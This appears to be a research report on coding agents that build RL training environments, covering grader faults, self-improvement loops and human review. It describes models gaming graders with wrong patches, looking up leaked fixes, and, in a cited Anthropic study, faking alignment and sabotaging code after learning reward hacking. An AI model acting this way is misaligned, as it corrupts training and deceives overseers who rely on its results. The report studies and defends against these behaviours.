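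Self-play alone gained only 1.4 points in Liang and colleagues' experiment, against 7.8 in Wei and colleagues' on the same benchmark. Wei and colleagues used 512 GPUs, and their model probably had more easy improvements left because it hadn't yet been through RL. Liang and colleagues' best student still scored well below its teacher, which reached 38.5% on SWE-bench Pro. Their experiment mainly shows an efficient way to pass on a stronger model's skill.

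A few projects let the improved system direct its own next update. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B up to 30 hours to change its weights and scaffold, with each accepted version directing the work that followed. When asked to improve its knowledge, the system went from 82% to 85% and then 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but it fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on a science test and from 12.4% to 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Since building environments is largely terminal work, this version would probably have been worse at it than the original. In *RSIGym*, a similar project, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents improve training data, settings and scaffolds, which raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.7% to 50.3%. According to Qu and colleagues, the *RSIGym* experiments didn't test whether the updated systems could take over the research.

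The experiments differ a lot in what people or outside models continued to supply:

| Study | Length | Did later gains shrink? | Supplied from outside | Comparison with human-made tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3 rounds | No scores by round | Grid generator, grader, design guidelines | None; random settings were the baseline |
| Wei and colleagues | 150 steps | Improved steadily | Working containers, validity checks, bug-setting instructions | Equal training steps; self-play did better |
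| Liu and colleagues | 400 iterations | Held up late in the run | Documents, list of skills, reward formulas | Equal iterations, with extra compute for design |
| Liang and colleagues | 3 rounds | Too noisy to tell | 101 issues, a stronger teacher, Kimi K3's examples | Not at equal cost |
| Bailey and colleagues | 200 rounds | Avoided the usual early plateau | Proof checker, target problems | Compared with ordinary RL |

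### What is the loop gain?

Nobody has measured loop gain for coding agents that build environments. Loop gain should count only the improvement that comes from having a better builder, but a model also improves from one round to the next when it trains for longer on tasks from a builder that never changes. Dividing one round's gain by the previous round's gives 0.9 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.5 on Terminal-Bench for Liang and colleagues' teacher-assisted runs, but these ratios are noisy and don't separate the two effects.

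Chen and colleagues' grids allow a crude estimate of the loop gain, meaning how much further improvement each point of improvement produces through better design, because two versions of the same model were used as designers. Training on random settings raised the three-piece score by 25.6 points. Using the trained model as the designer instead of the untrained one added 6.5 points, which gives a loop gain of about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.24 for four pieces and 0.20 for five. If the loop gain stayed at 0.25 in every round, repeating the loop would eventually add about a third to the first gain and then level off.

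This number isn't a reliable estimate for AI companies. A designer that can change only 24 settings has little room to show greater skill, which lowers the estimate. But the 6.5 points came from two redesigns, so each had a smaller effect, and the choice of prompt probably inflated the total.

To measure this properly, researchers would give an early and a late version of the same builder the same compute and source material, and have each build a set of environments. They would then train two identical copies of a model, one on each set, and test how well each copy builds environments. Liu and colleagues' designer would be a good builder to test first because its games changed visibly over a single run.

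## What goes wrong in agent-built environments, and which faults can software catch?

Software is good at catching a fault when it can run something that exposes it, such as a correct solution that the grader rejects. It is much worse at telling whether a simulated office resembles a real one. The main faults fall into six groups, and most of these examples use the date library from earlier:

| Fault | Example | Effect on training |
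|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts wrong work | The tests try only 2024, so a fix that works only for that year passes | Rewards the shortcut |
| The grader rejects correct work | A test requires an error message that the bug report never mentions | Penalises good attempts and rewards lucky guesses |
| The task is impossible or underspecified | The container lacks a library that every solution needs | Wastes the attempts, because they all fail |
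| The answer has leaked | A later version of the library, with the fix, is in a cache | Rewards finding the answer |
| The simulation is unrealistic | A copy of a shop never runs out of stock | Builds habits that fail in real shops |
| Tasks are near-duplicates | 200 tasks differ only in the date | Gives too much practice at one skill |

### Graders that accept wrong work

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model for wrong patches (changes to the code) that would still pass the tests, then ran each passing patch alongside the developer's fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. A grader that seems safe with today's model may therefore be exploitable by its successor, the model the environment is meant to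 train.

These rates are higher than a developer should expect in training, because the attacking model saw the tests and part of the real fix. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% when the fix was withheld. Some of the differences were also harmless.

Models sometimes pass tests with wrong patches even when nobody asks them to. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from a public training set, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One patch only added a special case for the exact input in the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches from a model with 9 billion weights were wrong. They counted damage to any existing behaviour, whereas Rajan counted only failures on cases that the bug report described.

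Weak graders are also common in environments for terminal work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to audit three collections of training environments. Even in the cleanest collection, the audit rated only 35.8% of environments as free of faults and flagged 40.4% for graders that were too weak.

Passing a project's tests is often not enough to satisfy its maintainers. Reed's claim that maintainers would reject almost half of the accepted solutions comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR recruited four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

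The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the models' results so that a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style. The models also had only one try, while a human developer could have responded to the reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be different now.

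A grader that accepts wrong answers can do more damage in training than its initial error rate suggests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with graders designed to make mistakes. When one grader accepted answers that were nearly right, the model soon learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, almost every attempt earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

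Another grader accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and its accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run, made up the output, and eventually got almost nothing right. In some of the runs that collapsed, the grader's mistakes were rare at first. An audit before training can't establish how often a grader will be wrong later, because training leads the model to give more of the answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

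### Graders that reject correct work

In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, wrong rejections mostly slowed learning, because the model could learn to avoid the format that triggered them. They are harder to avoid in software tasks, where the hidden tests may require something the model can't infer from the information it has.

OpenAI measured this in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

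- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the instructions never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.
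- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%), although OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks outside the hard group. METR's maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible if this fault is concentrated in the tasks that strong models keep failing.

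Zhang and colleagues found that pattern in SWE-Gym, a training collection made from GitHub issues. The collection had passed the same before-and-after check agents use in their own pipelines. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for tests that might reject a correct fix. When either model flagged a test, an agent wrote another fix that followed the instructions but differed in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it.

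By this measure, the tests in 55% of 2,001 tasks rejected a reasonable fix. The measure still relied on a model to classify fixes as reasonable, and when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect tests, both agreed with the model in 33 cases. In a sample of 512 tasks, the fault affected 74% of those that the 9-billion-weight model never solved in eight attempts, but 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who saves tasks with a pass rate of zero for a stronger model may therefore be saving mostly broken ones.

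To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on three sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each:

| Training tasks | Average gain on two outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks of the same difficulty as the originals | 3.9 points |

About 28% of the original tasks rejected correct fixes, and the model gained less than half as much from the original set as from the audited one. This is some of the best evidence on how much damage flawed environments do, but the experiment covers only one small model. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that were solvable, which may explain part of the difference.

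Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't help, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The harmful tasks are those where some correct attempts pass and others fail. One task's instructions asked for a warning to users but didn't specify its wording. All eight attempts added one. Two happened to reproduce the original developer's sentence and passed, while four failed only because their wording was different, so GRPO rewarded the model for guessing that sentence.

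### Impossible tasks and leaked answers

Some generated tasks have no solution. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes 500 websites that a language model generated for training. Such sites can look plausible without working properly, so the paper's pipeline checks and repairs them before training. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5 tried 555 generated research tasks that had already passed automatic checks, with up to 256 attempts at each. It found no valid solution to 13% of them. Some of these may be solvable but very hard, though the developer still pays for the failed attempts.

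Other tasks become solvable once somebody improves the instructions. In *T1* (2026), a model audited 15,000 generated terminal tasks, accepting 5,902, rejecting 5,847 and rating the rest borderline. The developers then repaired 6,875 tasks by changing only the instructions. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks went from no successes in eight attempts to seven after they added one sentence to its instructions.

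A leaked answer has the opposite effect and makes a hard task too easy. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, gives examples from bug-fixing tasks. When the agent had to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the fix there. In other tasks, it downloaded the latest source code or looked up the original discussion of the bug. These attempts can pass every test, but they teach the model to search for published answers, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

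Xiaomi deletes later commits, leftovers from building the project and any caches that might contain the solution, and it blocks network access. A developer can't remove solutions from the model's memory in the same way. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their instructions alone. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required.

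Invented tasks avoid this problem because nobody has published a fix for them, but the agent that builds the task can still leave its own solution in the container.

### Unrealistic worlds and near-duplicates

Nobody seems to have measured how often a simulation is too unrealistic to be useful. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which describes simulated office work, warns that its environments may leave out some languages and whole kinds of task and failure. It recommends comparing them with a record of real work, which a developer may not have.

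Software can at least check that an invented world is consistent. Xiaomi uses an agent to compare names, totals and dates across the files and databases of each simulated workplace. But a consistent workplace can still be unrealistically tidy, as GPT-5's invented worlds were.

Near-duplicate tasks are easier to detect when they share text than when an agent has given the same puzzle new names and numbers. They are a particular risk when agents rewrite old tasks to make new ones, because a mistake in the parent task can pass to all its descendants. The pipeline in *T1* limits how many tasks can come from the same parent. Developers must also keep near-duplicates of training tasks out of their tests, or a model will seem to have learned a general skill when it has only seen the same task before. The test websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* therefore share no page templates with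 the training sites.

### What the automatic checks catch

The easiest check is to run a known solution, as the repository pipelines do. Xiaomi runs the tests eight times with the developer's fix and eight times without it, because a test that passes only sometimes would make rewards random. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) requires the reference solution to earn full marks on every hidden case. But running a correct solution can't show whether the grader also accepts wrong ones.

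Deliberately wrong solutions help catch graders that accept wrong answers. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, for example by shuffling rows or replacing numbers with blanks. Five of the graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations were missing. Testing graders this way doesn't need a language model, and it found faults that attacking agents had missed.

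Agents told to attack a grader are better at finding shortcuts that a model might take. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks and found that 22% of the tasks allowed it. They then had a weaker model alternate between attacking the graders and repairing them. On 102 tasks, attacks by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded 70% of the time before this process and 12% after it, while honest attempts succeeded almost as often as before.

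That is encouraging for the feedback loop, in which an agent has to write graders for a successor that is better at cheating. The protection was much weaker when the attacker could read the grader's code, and 63% of those attacks still succeeded. Xiaomi also uses an attacking agent, and repeats the cleanup until the agent can't find a way to cheat in any environment. The agent found many exploits that the developers hadn't seen in earlier training.

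The pass rate from repeated ordinary attempts can't distinguish a hard task from a faulty one. Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times, then has a second agent read the attempts and judge which ones actually solved it. If the second agent judges that a failing attempt was correct or a passing one was wrong, Xiaomi examines the task again.

How useful a second model is as a reviewer depends on what it has to judge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models were good at judging whether a test required something that the instructions left out. Just by reading, Claude agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT on 95%. These rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which tests to investigate based on what the models had flagged.

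Rajan's reviewer did much worse at predicting what code would do. When asked whether new tests would reject known wrong patches, it said yes in 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the test, and it was wrong in 30 of them. A model also wrote the tests, and 62% of those that Rajan could check rejected the developer's own fix. Developers should therefore run the code whenever that would settle the question, and use a reviewing model for matters such as unclear instructions.

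*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) combines the two for computer-use tasks. One model judges an attempt by reading its record, and an agent investigates the attempt separately. If their verdicts differ from the grader's, the grader may need fixing. Training uses only the finished grader, because running the agent on every attempt would be expensive.

Developers also have to watch for reward hacking during training. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about this fault most. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), developers checked the records from 147 environments every one to three days. They searched for attempts that read the grader's files or looked at later commits, and for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which can mean that one fixed answer earns points everywhere. They also reconstructed the three best results in each environment to see what the model had actually done.

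At Xiaomi, a grading agent sets an attempt's reward to zero when it confirms cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout the main training runs, but that figure excludes any cheating the agent missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) offers a way to test for misses. It plants shortcuts in the environment and automatically records when a model takes one, so detection doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A model could still find other shortcuts, which this method wouldn't record.

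### How much does filtering help?

Suppose an agent builds 10,000 tasks and 20% of them are faulty. A check removes 80% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones. This leaves 400 faulty tasks and 7,200 sound ones, so 5.3% of the remaining 7,600 are faulty.

The benefit of a second check, equally accurate on its own, depends on whether it makes the same mistakes:

| | Sound tasks | Faulty tasks | Share faulty |
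|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| After one check | 7,200 | 400 | 5.3% |
| After a second check with unrelated mistakes | 6,480 | 80 | 1.2% |
| After a second check with the same mistakes | 7,200 | 400 | 5.3% |

The same problem arises between a builder and its checker. Suppose a model treats 28 February as the date one year after 29 February, and writes a test that requires this. If the same model reviews the task, it will probably treat the date the same way and approve the task. The builder has already fixed the faults it detected, so the remaining faults are ones this model tends to miss. If it caught only 30% of them as a checker, 1,400 of the remaining 8,600 tasks would be faulty, or 16.3%.

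A model from another company should help, but models trained on much of the same text may share some assumptions. Running code helps more, as long as someone thinks to try a solution that returns 1 March.

The share of faulty tasks is also an imperfect measure of the damage, because a filter can remove many faulty tasks and still leave nearly all of the harmful training in place. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, removing the never-solved tasks would have eliminated 40% of the tasks that rejected correct fixes, but only 4% of the cases in which such a task affected what the model learned.

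### Can reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

Training a model to pass tests can teach it bad coding habits that fall short of cheating. A model that Xiaomi trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks on input and added code for situations that might never arise. These changes made the code more likely to pass but harder to maintain. When a grading agent also compared the quality of the passing solutions, the model wrote smaller and more precise patches.

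Anthropic published more serious evidence in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt to sabotage code, although the training hadn't rewarded any of this.

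Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating avoided this problem, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. That instruction seems to have stopped the model from treating the cheating as part of a generally bad character.

The researchers made cheating unusually likely by describing it to the model and choosing vulnerable environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. It does show that a weak grader can affect much more than the skill being trained.

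## Which decisions still need people?

Agents write much of the code and measure how hard the tasks are, but people still usually choose the skill to train, say what counts as good work in fields without exact answers, and decide what to do when a training run goes wrong. People make some of these decisions because agents make them badly, a reason that better agents would remove. They make others because a company wants a person to be accountable for the result, however good the agents are.

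### Who does each step

In almost every documented case, a person chooses which skill to train. Somebody at NVIDIA told Codex to teach a model to count stars, and DeepSeek builds environments from its employees' reports of failures. Many buyers of environments start from a benchmark. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that customers want to reach the top of a given leaderboard and that Mercor works out how many tasks that would take.

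Agents have made smaller choices of this kind, as when Chen and colleagues' model divided its practice among eight grid sizes. An agent could also read a table of test scores and choose to work on the lowest, but tests don't cover every weakness. Most people Foody asks say that 60% or 70% of their tasks involve dealing with others, yet he guesses that about 1% of benchmarks test this. Whether a company should make its next model better at contract law or at breaking into computers depends on its business and the risks it will accept.

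Someone then has to supply knowledge of the work. For a bug fix, the repository already contains most of it. For legal work, Mercor hires lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins, who write a scenario based on a real project. They outline the data room (the collection of documents lawyers on a case would search), listing the messages, files and file sizes. This outline is meant to make the data room less tidy than the worlds GPT-5 invented. Models help write the documents, and Mercor loads them into copies of Google's office programs. One task is to find the maximum liability of an oil-tanker company under a petroleum law.

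Lawyers also write the rubric that defines success. This is hard because a task can have many good answers and even more possible mistakes. For a slide deck, Foody says, the expert has to imagine ten different good decks and dozens of mistakes. He considers this the step that needs people most. He guesses that if Mercor were trying to improve Anthropic's Claude Fable and had Fable write the criteria for its own mistakes, half of them might be wrong, which would make them too noisy for training.

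Agents now write most of the code, and calibrating difficulty mostly means running attempts and counting successes. Foody's ideal task is one the model solves once or twice in 16 attempts (about 6% to 12%). A person still chooses the target range. Someone also has to decide whether a task the model never solves is hard or broken, though developers such as Xiaomi now give much of that work to agents.

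Approval involves both people and agents. Before Mercor accepts a rubric, it runs ten attempts by the model it wants to improve and scores them all. Reviewing agents and people then check whether the scores match the quality of the work. Foody doesn't say how many of the attempts a person reads. At DeepSeek, an agent inspects the attempts.

The last decision is whether to stop a training run. In *Avalon-M1*, the developers checked for cheating themselves, while Xiaomi gave that job to an agent. Software can also pause a run as soon as a number looks wrong, much faster than someone reading the logs could. But then somebody has to decide whether to remove a few environments, go back to an earlier version of the model or throw away weeks of training.

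If an agent made fewer mistakes than the person it would replace, most companies would happily let it calibrate difficulty, and probably write rubrics too. Approving a batch and stopping a run raise a separate concern from accuracy, because an agent that approves its successor's training can influence how the successor behaves. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, the model ended up trying to sabotage code. A model like that would be a terrible choice to approve the next model's training, even if it were an excellent programmer.

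### Are human experts indispensable?

Foody argues that people are still needed, "almost definitionally", because measuring what a model can't yet do requires something more capable than the model. He allows some exceptions. A program can check answers in mathematics and some coding. In cybersecurity, an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other, though people still help make the setting realistic. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one creates.

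The argument is too broad, because a grader doesn't have to be better than the model if it knows something the model doesn't. Whoever hides 37 failed logins in a file knows the answer without searching for it. The same method could work in a data room: an agent could decide which contract contains the damaging clause, write the other documents around it and grade attempts on whether they find the clause. Zeng and colleagues also found that a weaker model could make graders much harder for a stronger model to cheat. None of this helps much with deciding which of two legal memos is more persuasive, so Foody is probably right about the large part of office work that depends on taste or professional judgement.

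He also has a strong financial interest in the answer, because Mercor sells experts' time. Its experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. Sequoia Capital's interviewer put the company's annualised revenue at roughly $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier.

The best evidence in the talk is a training run on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks, which raised an open-weight model's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model also scored higher on other tests of professional work. This shows that a model can learn a lot from tasks made with experts, but Mercor didn't compare them with tasks that agents had made alone. The computing cost about $500,000. At the $2,000 per task that Foody mentions for legal work, the 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million. A company training on this scale would therefore save far more by automating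 the experts' work than by using less compute.

### What the spending shows

Buyers' spending is better evidence than Mercor's statements, because buyers don't share Mercor's interest. Barber and Denain, citing a report in The Information, say Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion a year on environments. That figure doesn't show how much the company later spent, and the money would not necessarily all have gone to outside firms, since AI companies also build environments themselves.

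The budget looks smaller next to Anthropic's other costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of running models for customers. Half a year of the discussed budget would be $500 million, about 6% of that.

Experts' pay makes up much of the price of a task they create. In Foody's example, a task takes ten hours at $150 an hour, so it costs Mercor $1,500 before profit. He says some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would spend $1.2 billion a year. Two would spend more than Mercor's entire revenue, so many tasks must be much cheaper. Foody's full price range is $50 to $10,000 per task.

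AI companies still pay large sums for human judgement even though an agent can build an environment for a few dollars. They evidently don't consider the agents' work equivalent to the experts'. But a company that spends far more on compute than on tasks may pay a lot for a small improvement in quality, so its spending doesn't show that training would fail without the experts.

Google's proposed deal with Mechanize suggests that a different kind of human skill is scarce. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* describes a plan to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively for more than $1.5 billion. This is narrower than the purchase that Dwarkesh Patel described to Greenblatt. Mechanize had announced a funding round in April that valued it at $500 million (Gonzales, 2026, *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*).

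Google had completed the deal by 12 September. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Business Insider report, calls it a talent acquisition. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved as well. Mechanize is expected to continue under another chief executive. IT之家 doesn't give a final price, so the $1.5 billion discussed in the talks remains unconfirmed.

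If the price was close to that, Google paid a very large amount for a small group of people and a licence that Mechanize can also sell to others. This fits Greenblatt's view that knowing which environments to build has mattered more than hiring extra experts. A dozen engineers may be able to design systems that write rubrics for every profession, even though they couldn't write all the rubrics themselves. The deal is still weak evidence about environments in particular, because the recruits work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL. Google also wanted to catch up in coding, where some of its recent models had disappointed.

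### Checking every task, a sample or only the totals

A company that wants people to approve its environments has to decide how many tasks they will read. In the invented example, the first automatic check left 7,600 tasks, of which 400 were faulty. At half an hour each, reading them all would take 3,800 hours, or nearly two years for one full-time reviewer. At Foody's $150 an hour, this would cost $570,000, or $75 per task. Building a task from a GitHub issue can cost around 60 cents in model usage, so reviewing it would cost more than 100 times as much.

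A random sample of 300 tasks would take only 150 hours. The reviewers would expect to find about 16 faulty ones, a rate of 5.3%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.053 × 0.947 ÷ 300) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.8% and 7.8%. The margin depends mainly on the size of the sample. If the batch had 7.6 million tasks, 300 would still be enough for an estimate this precise.

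Checking a sample lets reviewers estimate the fault rate but does little to lower it. After they removed the 16 faulty tasks they found, 384 faulty tasks would remain in the batch. But they would know whether to accept the whole batch or send it back for another round of automatic checks.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. Suppose that in eight of the 7,600 tasks, the grader gives full marks to a model that deletes the record of its own actions, a much worse fault than a vague instruction. The chance that a sample of 300 includes none of the eight is about 72%. If the reviewers find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the batch contains fewer than about 75 such tasks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight, they would need to read around 2,400 tasks, which would take 1,200 hours.

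| What people check | Hours | Cost | Faulty tasks found, of 400 | Chance of seeing one of the eight worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 3,800 | $570,000 | 400 | 100% |
| A random sample of 300 | 150 | $22,500 | about 16 | 28% |
| Summary measures only | a few | under $1,000 | none directly | only if the totals look odd |

The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which is generous.

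Even eight tasks could matter, because a model practises on each one many times. With 64 attempts per use of a task and five uses, as in Mechanize's cost estimate, the model would make 2,560 attempts at the eight worst. If it discovers the trick in one attempt out of 64, GRPO will reward that attempt strongly. Nobody knows how many such tasks it takes to change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and opportunities to cheat were far more common in Anthropic's experiment.

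Checking only summary measures, such as pass rates and average scores, takes a few hours regardless of batch size. A reviewer would notice a sudden collapse in scores. But a weak grader tends to push scores up, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with approximate answers, and a reviewer could mistake the rise for learning. A separate test with a reliable grader would have exposed the problem in that experiment, so summary measures are much more useful when they include tests not used in training.

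A developer can also choose what people read. Good candidates are tasks on which two automatic checks disagree, attempts with surprisingly high scores, and any task that involves passwords, permissions or logs. Reading these finds many more faults per hour than reading at random. But a fault that no check has noticed won't look suspicious, so the developer still needs the random sample to estimate how much the checks are missing.

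### Keeping people in the loop by design

Some researchers think people should stay involved even in steps that agents could take over. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should aim for AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone. Both work at Meta, and Weston has helped develop several methods that let models set their own tasks or grade their own answers.

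They give two reasons, speed and safety. People and AI systems are currently good at different things, and researchers took many wrong turns before finding past breakthroughs. These often combined new data with a new method, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network together transformed image recognition. A model built to collaborate should help people find the next such combination sooner. As for safety, if people take part in every round, they have more chances to notice that the system is pursuing the wrong goal and to correct it.

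Weston and Foerster want developers to measure how well models collaborate on research and to train them to do it better, much as they have done with coding. People and models would choose problems together, build benchmarks, design experiments and study the failures. Mercor already does something similar on a small scale. Its experts can ask an AI assistant where a model went wrong in a recorded attempt, and Foody says this makes it much more efficient to write tasks and graders.

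The safety argument is stronger than the one about speed. Weston and Foerster report no experiment comparing models working with people to models working alone, and their case for speed depends partly on AI being too immature to improve itself fully. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. As that happens, people will contribute less to the speed of research, while AI's mistakes may become more serious and harder to notice. A company could then have to choose between going faster and keeping people involved, two goals that Weston and Foerster mostly treat as compatible.

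Human review need not become the bottleneck if the tasks are long. Nesov estimates that a company could use about 1.9 million long tasks in three months with $3 billion of computing. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 950,000 hours and cost about $143 million, less than 5% of the computing bill. Mercor's experts worked more than twice that many hours in one quarter, so the labour exists, at least for ordinary kinds of work.

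Having people review every one of a billion short tasks would be impractical. Even at one minute each, it would cost $2.5 billion, almost as much as the computing. Very long tasks would also be expensive to review. Foody expects developers to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and nobody can check one of those properly in 30 minutes. If each of the 1.9 million tasks needed ten hours of review, the cost would be about $2.9 billion.

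Reviewing only a sample of the tasks would avoid most of this expense, and co-improvement allows that as long as people understand what they read. Once a model writes better legal memos than the lawyers who review them, more time won't be enough for the lawyers to find its mistakes. They will need help from other models, and so will have to trust what those models show them.

Weston and Foerster discuss a rival vision, an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn mainly by acting and running experiments on their own. Its supporters concede that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene and so requires a great deal of trust. A developer could build some of that trust gradually by recording how often human reviewers overturn an agent's decisions and reducing the review as the rate falls. This would work for common faults, such as vague instructions. But even 300 reviews without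 an overturned decision would be very little evidence that the agent can be trusted with the eight worst tasks in the batch.

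## What does the use of coding agents inside AI companies show?

Agents write most of the code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they have probably sped up AI progress at Anthropic. Published figures on their effect range from eight times as much code to no significant speed-up in research, mostly because they measure different things. None of the three companies appears to publish how many of its training environments are built by agents, which is the number that matters most for the feedback loop.

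*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes two views of this trend. Some observers expect fully automated research to follow, while others see the trend as a mundane extension of existing software.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*:

| Figure | What Anthropic counted |
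|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Lines added to the production codebase that the company can trace to Claude, as of May 2026 |
| 8 times as much code | Lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| 4 times as much output | The median guess of 130 research staff in March 2026, compared with having no AI model at all |
| 76% success | Sessions on the most open-ended tasks in which Claude Code clearly succeeded without needing corrections, in May 2026 |

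The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and other software generated some of the rest. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. But the figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer plans a feature in detail and Claude writes all the code, that code counts as 100% Claude's.

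Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. An agent that writes 400 lines where a careful engineer would write 100 raises the figure without getting more done.

The staff poll comes closer to measuring useful work. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The question sensibly leaves out work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less than four years of work.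 The company expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

The success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Claude judged the sessions, so the judge may miss some of the same errors as the agent. If a user accepts flawed work without noticing, the session contains no correction for the judge to find. Anthropic also warns that the rate can change when people start giving Claude different work.

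### Why more code doesn't mean as much more work

Anthropic explains part of the gap with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much the whole process can speed up. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and agents make that part eight times faster, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.65 of a week, so the engineer gets about 1.5 times as much done.

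AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training code by 23%. This shortened Gemini's training by only about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, which implies that the code had taken up roughly 5% of the training time.

Human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, so Claude reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. People or other tests would still have had to find the rest.

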